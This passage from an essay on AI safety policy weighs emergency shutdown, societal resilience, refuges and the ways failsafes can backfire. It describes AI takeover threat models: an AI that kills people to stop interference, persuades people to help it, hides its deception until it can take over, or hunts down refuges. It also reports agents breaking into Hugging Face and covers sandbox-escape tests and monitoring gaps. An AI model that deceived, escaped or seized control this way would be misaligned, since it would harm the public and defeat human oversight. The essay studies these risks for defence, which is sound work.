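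Some measures, which participants called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure. Such measures are good candidates for advance approval because officials can order them without first identifying the danger. But participants found they had no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk or of how to disconnect it.

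Advance approval would also reduce the reluctance to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Such a plan could let the engineer on duty pause a system for an hour without asking anyone, but allow only ministers to order a regional shutdown. It should also cover what happens if the ministers can't be reached, since a danger that cuts communications would otherwise block the response.

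Even a simple trading halt takes a lot of preparation. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports that on each of the four days in March 2020 when a 7% fall halted trading, American exchanges opened a conference call with regulators before prices reached the threshold. Because the threshold was already set, nobody had to debate whether the fall was serious enough. Even a short delay in carrying out a halt could give a fast AI system time to do a great deal. One futures exchange stopped trading by hand, which took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time.

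Some governments have begun to include AI in their general emergency plans. China's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Officials can start from the general plan when an incident doesn't fit an AI-specific rule, but the listing doesn't specify when they should act.

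The officials in the European exercises needed international cooperation, but found negotiations too slow during the crisis. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests preparing procedures that international organisations can start without waiting for governments to agree. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This works only if the crisis falls within an organisation's mandate, and an unforeseen one may not.

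## A society able to survive and recover, whatever the cause

The other way to make a safeguard general is to protect what a danger would harm, whatever the cause. An emergency shutdown only helps if someone notices the danger in time, but a town with a month's stored food is better off whether or not anyone saw the trouble coming.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this societal resilience and divides it into four functions: resisting a shock by making it less likely or less severe, absorbing it by keeping critical services going, recovering afterwards, and adapting so that the next shock does less damage. Societal resilience is broader than the last of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence, but much of the same preparation serves both.

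Services depend on one another, so strengthening one may achieve little. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

### What the main measures cover

Food stores protect against more kinds of catastrophe than almost any other measure, because people need to eat whatever the cause. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for a few days could cause a severe shock to supply chains, and considers food the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

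Stored food eventually runs out. If harvests fail for several years, people need ways to produce food without the things they might lack, such as sunlight, fertiliser or fuel. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) suggests testing ways to increase food production rapidly in a global shortage.

Power and water companies can prepare by keeping manual controls. If an attack disables their software, engineers can still open a valve or close a circuit breaker by hand, as long as the equipment allows it and the staff know how. But most water pumps need electricity, so a water company also needs generators and fuel. Staff also need instructions they can read during a power cut, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for one on a computer.

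Masks and clean air protect against diseases nobody has identified. A good mask catches airborne particles whatever microbe they carry, and air filters do the same for a whole room. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks block half of those infections and cleaner air blocks half of the rest, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure helps against a disease that spreads through water or insects, or one that attacks crops.

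Hardened software gives an intruder fewer ways in, whether the intruder is a criminal, a state or an AI system. Many security flaws come from older programming languages that let a program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding a project to translate code written in these languages into a safer one. Engineers can also divide networks into sections, so that they can isolate an infected part while the rest keeps working. They can keep backups on machines with no network connection, but a backup made after the break-in may also be infected, so they need to keep older copies as well.

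Continuity of government matters because somebody has to decide who gets the stored food and when to reconnect the networks. During the Cold War, the United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for this purpose, though Beckstead points out that officials might not have had time to reach them after a missile warning. Gruetzemacher doubts that today's plans are adequate, and would judge any recovery partly by whether it leaves people able to change course later. A recovery that restored electricity but left a small group in control of everything would fail by that standard.

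### Keeping control recoverable, and making shutdown survivable

According to Gruetzemacher, these preparations are meant to ensure that people can always regain control of AI, even if doing so would bring extreme losses. They are also meant to limit the harm from a drastic shutdown, so that leaders would dare to order one.

For the first aim, Gruetzemacher wants experts to identify every scenario in which people could never regain control, and then to list the conditions that would keep recovery possible, such as physical off switches at power stations. That list could have gaps, but it is probably much shorter than a list of what an AI might do, because people would need the same few things to recover in many different cases. If the technical routes were closed, a capable AI could still try to persuade people to help it. Gruetzemacher counts making an AI rely on persuasion as progress because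 persuasion is more likely to fail, but nobody knows how much more likely when the AI is much cleverer than the people it is trying to persuade.

The second aim can change a decision even if the danger stays the same. Suppose an AI system might kill a billion people, and a shutdown would certainly stop it but would kill 100 million by cutting off food, water and medical care. Counting only expected deaths, leaders should order the shutdown if they think the chance of the AI disaster is above 10%. If food stores and manual controls reduce the deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, the threshold falls to 1%. Leaders could then act on much weaker evidence, which may be all they have early on.

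Gruetzemacher expects both kinds of preparation to help deter an AI takeover. If a system's opponents could survive a shutdown, they might be willing to use one, and a system planning to take over would have to allow for that. This would deter only a system that weighs its chances, so it would not prevent accidents.

### A refuge for 150 people

If every other measure fails, a small group might survive somewhere isolated. Jebari proposes underground refuges that people would occupy all the time, unlike Cold War shelters, which stood empty until an alarm. People already inside would depend much less on a warning. They would also be protected from a pathogen that spreads before anyone shows symptoms, which people taking shelter after an alarm could bring in.

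Each refuge would house about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40. The number comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. The state would choose residents at random, as it chooses jurors, and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small permanent crew would include engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists.

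The refuge would need provisions for at least a few decades, so residents would grow plants without soil and keep fish. A small nuclear reactor would supply power. Jebari also wants tools and manuals for rebuilding industry, because earlier generations have used up most of the easily extracted coal and oil. Frozen fertilised eggs would add genetic variety.

People inside a refuge might open the doors too early because they want to look for relatives, so Jebari suggests requiring a majority vote to open them, or a temporary lock triggered by a dramatic fall in world share prices. Like any automatic trigger, this one could go off for no good reason or too late.

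Jebari bases the cost of a refuge on that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost less than 3% of the $700 billion that Jebari roughly estimates for building a Moon colony of 80 people, which would cost another $150 billion a year to run. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) suggests using nuclear submarines themselves as refuges, since they can already supply their crews with energy, oxygen and fresh water for years.

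### What refuges would add

Beckstead replies that much of this protection already exists. In 2014, the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, each typically carrying more than 100 people and able to stay underwater for over 90 days. Switzerland had enough shelter space for its whole population, stocked with four and a half months of food. There were also more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who know how to live without modern technology and would be hard for most catastrophes to reach.

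Existing shelters, submarines and uncontacted peoples can't fully substitute for Jebari's refuge. Beckstead notes that existing shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food, and submarine crews may include too few women to repopulate the world. Uncontacted peoples might survive but never rebuild an industrial society. Still, all three make it less likely that the only survivors would be the people in a refuge.

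According to Beckstead, a refuge is worth building only if a global catastrophe happens, the residents survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Many catastrophes would kill the residents, and many others would leave so many survivors elsewhere that the refuge's 150 would make little difference.

A worldwide food shortage is one of the more promising cases for a secret refuge. Suppose there is enough food to feed everyone for four months, but the next harvest is a year away. If people share the food equally, it runs out eight months early. A third of them could live through the year, but only if the other two thirds got nothing, and fighting over the food might leave nobody with enough. A refuge would have its own supply and could stay out of the conflict. But as Beckstead points out, an armed group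 that seized a grain store might survive too.

Refuges might also help after a social collapse by keeping food, tools and skilled people in one place. Scattered survivors might have more of all three in total but be unable to organise.

Jebari's main argument is that a refuge would protect against dangers nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answers that if refuges would rarely decide the outcome in the catastrophes we know about, we should assume the same of the ones we don't. This is a reasonable starting point for judging any general safeguard. But Beckstead considers only one catastrophe at a time and leaves combinations for others to study. If a pandemic killed most people and a war then destroyed much of the remaining food, the survivors of the pandemic might not survive the war, while a refuge with supplies for decades could outlast both.

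### How a catastrophe could reach everyone

Whether a refuge helps depends on how the catastrophe would finish off the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways:

- **Ubiquity:** the harm is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be, such as a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere.
- **Vector:** people carry the harm with them, as they do an infectious disease.
- **Agency:** someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody.
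- **Habitat:** the environment can no longer support people, for example because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need.
- **Capability:** humanity loses an ability it needs for long-term survival, perhaps because civilisation collapses and never recovers.

The refuge would have to be completely sealed to protect people from a toxin in the air. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* examines refuges that need nothing from the surface, and suggests making food chemically and removing waste heat through pipes, groundwater or ice. But a refuge with 30 years of supplies can't outlast a toxin that remains deadly for 100 years. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets may eventually be the solution to this kind of danger. Dust in the atmosphere is easier to survive because it settles over time.

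Refuges are best suited to protecting people against disease. Their weak point is the yearly change of residents, because a pathogen that stays hidden for longer than the quarantine could get in with the new arrivals. Having several refuges would help, if their changes were staggered. With six refuges changing residents two months apart, only about one would have taken in new people while a pathogen spread unnoticed for two months.

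A hostile agent is much harder to hide from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They think refuges like Jebari's could increase resilience even against agents, but Beckstead counts runaway AI among the catastrophes that would destroy any refuge. Beckstead's view is more persuasive if the AI is very capable. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but replacing 150 residents a year would produce 3,000 former residents in 20 years. An AI could also search construction records or look for the refuge's waste heat. A refuge is more likely to survive a terrorist group, or an AI that depends on machines it can no longer repair.

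### Surviving without regaining control

A refuge offers almost no protection against permanent disempowerment. If people gradually lose their influence over society to AI systems, there may be no moment when anyone would seal the doors. The residents would be ordinary citizens who return after a year to the same institutions as everyone else. Even if they stayed inside, these 150 people would have no more power over the world than the billions outside. Beckstead leaves lasting totalitarian rule out of the analysis for a similar reason, saying that refuges would do little to reduce its harm.

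Other kinds of resilience, such as food and power supplies that work without AI, have more to offer because they would make people less dependent on it. A population that can feed itself can more easily reject an AI system's decisions, because the worst that can happen if it switches the system off is less severe.

To keep their political influence, people also need courts, elections and news organisations that can challenge whoever runs the AI, and these must keep working even when everything seems to be going well. Unlike stockpiles, which can sit unused for years and still help in an emergency, these institutions may lose the ability to challenge decisions if nobody uses them to do so.

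### Evidence that preparation works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against harms from AI. Many of the measures are at an early stage, and nobody has evaluated them systematically. Research on natural disasters and public health provides indirect evidence that such measures can reduce damage and speed up recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but lists helping institutions recover from disruption as a goal to work towards.

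The International AI Safety Report also says that judging a resilience measure requires analysing the harm people foresee and how it might happen. This is a problem for anyone who values resilience as protection against dangers nobody has foreseen. Planners can still test a measure against several very different known dangers and trust it more if it helps with all of them.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually large test of preparation. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) reported that neither the index nor another international preparedness score correlated with countries' deaths from COVID-19 or how quickly they detected it. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of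 whether highly developed countries fared worse* found that most published attempts to test the index had judged it a failure, and that in several of them countries with higher scores had more deaths.

Timing was part of the problem, because the relationship between preparedness scores and death rates changed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was +0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

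Countries with good laboratories and records also count more of their cases and deaths, so they can look worse than neighbours that miss them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* took this into account, along with income. Reported figures for the first 300 days after each country's first case showed no clear link between preparedness and deaths. After adjusting for missing data and the age of the population, each 10% increase on the index went with about 10% fewer deaths, though the margin of error ran from no reduction to nearly 20%. The link was stronger over the first 100 days, at about 16%.

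Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the counting problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when they compared rich countries only with other rich countries, and emerging economies only with other emerging economies. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect a country's general capacity, such as its wealth and the quality of its institutions. They used the 2021 edition of the index, so the scores could also reflect what countries did after the pandemic began.

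A comparison within one country also gave mixed results. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared American states' 2019 scores on two preparedness indices with their COVID-19 mortality. In the first part of 2020, states with higher scores reported more deaths. In the next period, higher scores on one of the two indices were associated with lower excess mortality.

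Together, the later studies make it likely that better-prepared countries lost fewer people, but they don't show that preparedness programmes were the reason. General capacity, such as wealth and competent institutions, may have mattered more than any specific plan. That would be encouraging for resilience against unanticipated dangers, because such capacity helps in most emergencies, but a government can't build it as quickly as it can buy masks. Pandemics were also a widely expected danger, so even a strong result would show only that countries can prepare for dangers they expect.

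### Resilience when people disagree about the danger

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can still support resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero. They still want governments to make resilience their main strategy, because experts are unlikely to agree about the risks and policies should remain useful even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

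Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They expect three to help whatever happens with AI: protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building up expertise in government and research; and practical defences such as early-warning systems. The fourth includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition between developers, so that defenders have access to powerful AI. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend it cautiously for now. People who all support "resilience" can therefore disagree seriously about whether advanced AI should be widely available.

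*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) treats nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI, as the main alternative to resilience. It argues that restrictions would delay access only briefly because freely downloadable models are just months behind the best ones. If a society relies on restrictions alone, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could leave it exposed. The paper cites computer worms, which once let 15-year-olds bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their software and paying people to report flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

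That example is less reassuring for existential risks, because companies made many of those improvements after attacks had done billions of dollars of damage. Defenders also may not have the advantage in every field. The International AI Safety Report cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Resilience is also hard to fund. Its benefits are spread across society, so no single company gains enough to pay for it. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the British government's AI Security Institute has offered at most £4 million in total grants for protecting societal systems, while $500 billion has been pledged over four years for computing infrastructure through OpenAI's Stargate project. Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience requires many agencies and organisations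 to work together, which the US government does badly, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order.

The opposing view is that these preparations would be useless against a vastly superior system, which could study them, wait until it no longer needed human labour, and then choose an attack that left nobody to recover. Gruetzemacher says that researchers have neglected how to respond to a loss of control because they assume it would be unmanageable, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the development of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical limits that even a superintelligence has to obey, which leaves persuasion as the weak point.

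Resilience could be worth having even if it were useless against vastly superior AI systems, because many pathways to existential catastrophe don't involve them. Suppose such systems account for half the existential risk, and a set of measures halves the rest. The total risk then falls by a quarter. Someone who thinks such systems account for 95% of the risk would expect the same measures to reduce the total by only 2.5%, and would have good reason to spend the money on preventing anyone from building such systems instead.

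## Whether failsafes can make things worse

Besides wasting money, a failsafe could leave people in more danger than if they had done nothing. It could let AI become more powerful before its first failure, encourage people to take bigger risks, cause damage when used, or give too much power to whoever controls the failsafe.

### Postponing a failure until it is larger

Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. If she gets the chalk, she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer may be like giving her the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

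1. **Certain Failure:** a serious AI failure will happen, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common Decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

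If all four are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

Some evidence supports Comparison. *Automation and Its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) notes that training models on human feedback, a technique for aligning them with what people want, was arguably crucial to their commercial success. But one commenter on LessWrong's page about *AI Safety* observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If so, withholding safeguards might not slow them much. Another objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause or halt, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful.

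Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

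This answer sets a high standard for safety measures. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says it is more realistic to keep reducing weaknesses than to look for a perfect solution. A safeguard can also be worth having even if it only makes failure less likely. In an invented example, a failure is sure to happen and would do 10 units of harm. A safeguard that triples the harm but lowers the chance of failure to 25% would reduce the expected harm to 7.5 units.

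Holists reply that later failures matter as well as the first. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but fewer people die overall. The paper says that holists reject Comparison, but the example seems to count against Getting Worse, since the world is better off even though the first disaster is larger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept the example but doubt that AI resembles it, because a string of prevented accidents could attract more funding and bring the final disaster sooner.

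Mitigators deny Getting Worse, and their reply applies to a failsafe that limits damage, because it weakens the link between how powerful an AI is and how much harm it does when it fails. Suppose the harm from a first failure doubles with each year of AI progress. A safeguard that delays the failure by three years without limiting the damage makes the failure eight times as harmful. A failsafe that causes the same delay must prevent more than seven eighths of the damage to be worthwhile. If it causes a delay of only one year, it must prevent more than half.

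Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that this can work. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They are less hopeful about AI, because undoing damage is usually harder than causing it, and because mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. An even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but an average harm of 41 units.

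For existential risk, the worst kind of failsafe would stop every failure except the ones humanity couldn't survive. Emergency shutdown could come close to this, because it works best on a system confined to one data centre and worst on one that has spread around the world. A long run of successful shutdowns might then lead companies to build ever more powerful systems.

### Losing the warning

Small failures may also persuade people to stop developing more powerful AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing accidents could make a ban on such research less likely. They recommend "accident leveraging", or working hard after an accident to use it to bring about effective policy.

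Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for a ban that may never come or may not be needed. An accident would also have to be alarming enough to make governments act, but not so large that it was too late. Companies might describe a few deaths as a technical fault they could fix, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally.

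Recent evidence suggests that incidents can slow a company down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and it saw signs that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. But a two-week pause is far from a ban. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies may not learn properly from failures, because they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare without finding out exactly what went wrong.

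A failsafe can prevent harm and still warn the public if its operators have to report every use. If an emergency shutdown stops an AI's attack on a hospital, it leaves a record of what the AI tried to do, and the public can learn of it without anyone dying. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines a design that would produce such warnings deliberately. Developers would run an AI in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and give it the objective of pressing a shutdown button outside. An AI able to escape would press the button, revealing its ability before developers built anything stronger. This works only if the AI presses the button, its abilities don't grow in sudden jumps, and people stop when they get the warning.

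### Taking more risk because a safeguard exists

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules led people to drive more aggressively, which offset at least part of the benefit. This effect is called risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites similar findings from other fields, including one that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

Other evidence is weaker. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. A 2000 review by Hedlund, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found risk compensation in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought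 it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had.

By those criteria, AI companies are good candidates for risk compensation. A company knows it has a shutdown system, has commercial reasons to release models sooner, and sets its own schedule. A town's food stockpile is much less likely to affect how anyone develops AI.

There is little direct evidence of how developers respond to new safeguards, but a change to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is informative. The agent used to ask users for permission before running many commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most of these requests. The company had compared the check with 1,053 paid testers by showing each tester one clearly dangerous command. The testers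 refused 13.6% of these commands, and the check blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, so permission requests had protected users much less than they seemed to.

The automatic check also lets agents work longer without interruption, which could lead to risk compensation. The testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the check. If those rates held in ordinary use, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under the old system. Business customers using the check complete about 25% more code changes, which suggests that the increase in dangerous commands so far is much smaller than eightfold. But these are a company's figures about its own product, and they are weak evidence about rare commands that could do enormous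 damage.

People also take more risks as they get used to a system, even without a new safeguard. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more freedom as they gain experience. However, *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that developers of AI agents often try to reduce risks by making the agents less autonomous, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Reducing autonomy also limits the abilities that make the products valuable, so a convincing failsafe might tempt developers to loosen the restrictions.

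False confidence can also come from protection that covers less than people assume. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools. Even where monitoring works, staff may be too confident to act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

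One company may also rely on another's precautions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. In the model, stronger safety rules aimed at the right companies can make the final product safer, but weak rules that apply only to the specialist can make it less safe, because the developer has less reason to pay for safety if the specialist has to provide it. A government-run shutdown system could likewise lead companies to take fewer precautions of their own.

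If a failsafe stops half of all emergencies, risk compensation leaves people worse off only if it more than doubles the number of emergencies. The danger is greater when people greatly overestimate the failsafe. If they expect it to stop 90% of emergencies and so allow five times as many, but it stops only half, two and a half times as many will get through as with no failsafe.

### When the device does the damage

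Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the emergency shutdown button on reactor 4. Within seconds its power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

The button sent control rods down into the core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. But each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite stayed in the middle of the core, with water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed that water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core grew stronger at first.

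Chernobyl's emergency shutdown button worked properly when enough control rods were already partly inserted. On the night of the accident, during a test of a backup safety feature, the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them, and the reactor was running at low power, where it was unstable. Engineers had noticed the problem with the button in 1983 at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl. An advisory group to the IAEA concluded in 1992 that pressing the button may well have been decisive, although the reactor had other serious faults.

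A safety device has to work during an emergency, when conditions may be very different from those its designers had in mind. This is a particular concern with unanticipated dangers, because nobody can predict what the conditions will be.

An emergency shutdown of AI could pass every test and still cause a disaster when used on a large scale. Suppose ten AI systems, each run by a different company, share the work of balancing a power grid, and each can take on 20% more work than usual. If one company tests its shutdown switch, the other nine systems each take on about 11% more work, which they can handle. If two systems stop at once, the other eight would each need to take on 25% more, which they can't. The companies could test their switches every month without discovering this if they never tested two at the same time.

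Switching off data centres could also destabilise the grid directly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power almost at once. The grid's voltage and frequency rose, but it kept working. A national shutdown could remove much more demand, perhaps while also switching off the AI systems that help manage the grid.

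Chernobyl is a poor argument against reactor shutdown buttons. Reactors elsewhere shut down in emergencies every year without exploding, and after the accident engineers modified the control rods in the remaining reactors of the same type. People responsible for shutting down AI could similarly rehearse switching off several systems together and reduce demand in stages. They would have to repeat the rehearsals whenever an important service adopted AI because, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, wider use makes AI harder to remove. They would still have to decide what to do if a dangerous system left no time for a staged shutdown.

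### Who holds the switch

Someone with a switch that can turn off every advanced AI system can threaten a hospital, a newspaper or a rival government without using it. Selective use may be more tempting than a general shutdown, because the holder could keep the systems that serve its supporters and cut off everyone else's. To make sure the switch worked, a government would also need to know where the chips were and who was using them, which would help it watch its opponents.

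Governments already use similar powers over the internet. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Cutting off AI could do more harm than an internet shutdown if people relied on AI for payments or medical care as well as communication.

Attackers could also take over the switch. In 2017, hackers planted malicious software, later called Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant's emergency shutdown system, which was designed to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases. Surveillance systems have the same weakness. In 2024, American officials said hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered wiretaps. A central switch for AI would attract criminals seeking a ransom, states preparing for war, and perhaps an AI system trying to disable its rivals.

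But this power exists even without a public switch. AI companies can already cut off their customers, and cloud providers can cut off AI companies. A law could limit that power by specifying when a company may use it and who can overrule the company.

Sharing the keys among several people makes abuse harder but can also make the switch harder to use in an emergency. Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being out of reach when needed, and that these chances are independent:

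| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt holders can use the switch | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All five | less than 0.0001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys out of five is better in both respects than relying on one person. But if the same president appoints all five holders, their chances of abusing the switch aren't independent. Cremer and Kemp call research on existential risk elitist because its researchers are so unlike the wider population, and they recommend deliberative democratic processes. For a shutdown system, that might mean giving keys to courts, opposition parties or several countries, and asking a panel of citizens to review each use.

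Narrow legal triggers, which list the incidents that justify a shutdown, limit abuse but may leave out an unanticipated incident. The House bill's broad clause on unintended goals avoids this problem but gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a great deal of discretion. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting officials order a pause of a few hours on broad grounds and requiring a court to find specific evidence of danger before officials could extend it.

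A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which they may do routinely. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then extended some of them repeatedly until 2020. A sunset clause also leaves the equipment in place. If every chip still needs a permission signal after the law expires, whoever sends the signal can still withhold it. Legislators would therefore have to specify who disables the mechanism and accept that the protection ends too.

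### A test for proposals

Supporters of a failsafe should compare the whole risk with and without it, instead of counting only the emergencies it would stop. Let R be the existential risk without the failsafe, and g the factor by which delay and false confidence increase the danger it has to deal with. Let e be the fraction of that danger it removes. Let h be the existential risk from the device's own failures and side effects, and a the existential risk from abuse, such as a government using the switch to make its rule permanent. The failsafe reduces the total risk only if:

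R × g × (1 − e) + h + a < R

Suppose R is 10% and a remote switch for every advanced AI system would remove 30% of the danger. If companies take 20% more risk because the switch exists, the original danger falls only to 8.4%. If the switch itself adds 0.3 percentage points and its abuse adds 1.5, the total is 10.2%, and the world is safer without it. If sharing the keys lowers the risk of abuse to 0.3 points, the total is 9%, and the world is safer with the switch. A programme of food stores might remove only 3% of the danger, but it would clearly make the world safer if it had almost no effect on developers and little potential for abuse.

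These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. But supporters can provide evidence for each. They can ask companies whether they would release models sooner if the failsafe existed, rehearse shutting down several systems at once, and pay outside experts to try to seize the controls. They should then repeat the calculation with plausible estimates from critics. If the failsafe passes only with the supporters' own estimates, they haven't yet shown that it reduces risk.

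*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* asks whether its technique could meet a stricter standard, with a proof that adding it to other safeguards can help and never makes anyone less safe. Few failsafes could meet that standard, because almost any failsafe might make someone overconfident. A proposal can come closer by starting small. If a switch first covers one company's data centre and expires after a year, people can measure its side effects before they build one that covers a country.

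## What failsafes can and cannot guarantee

A failsafe can have few side effects and still not work on the day someone needs it. Its supporters could promise one of three things:

- A universal proof would show that it works for every AI system and every danger.
- A conditional proof shows that it works as long as certain stated assumptions are true.
- A lower probability means that a catastrophe is less likely with the failsafe than without it, though still possible.

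Nobody has proven that any failsafe works in all circumstances, and a perfect test for dangerous programs can't exist. Some proofs, such as the theorems on pessimistic agents and quantilizers, hold only under certain assumptions. They can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but an unlisted danger could also make an assumption false. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that a proof may define safety so narrowly that it allows some catastrophes. For example, a proof that an AI system never sends a message outside its building doesn't cover what an employee does after reading its answers. A provably safe system might also perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

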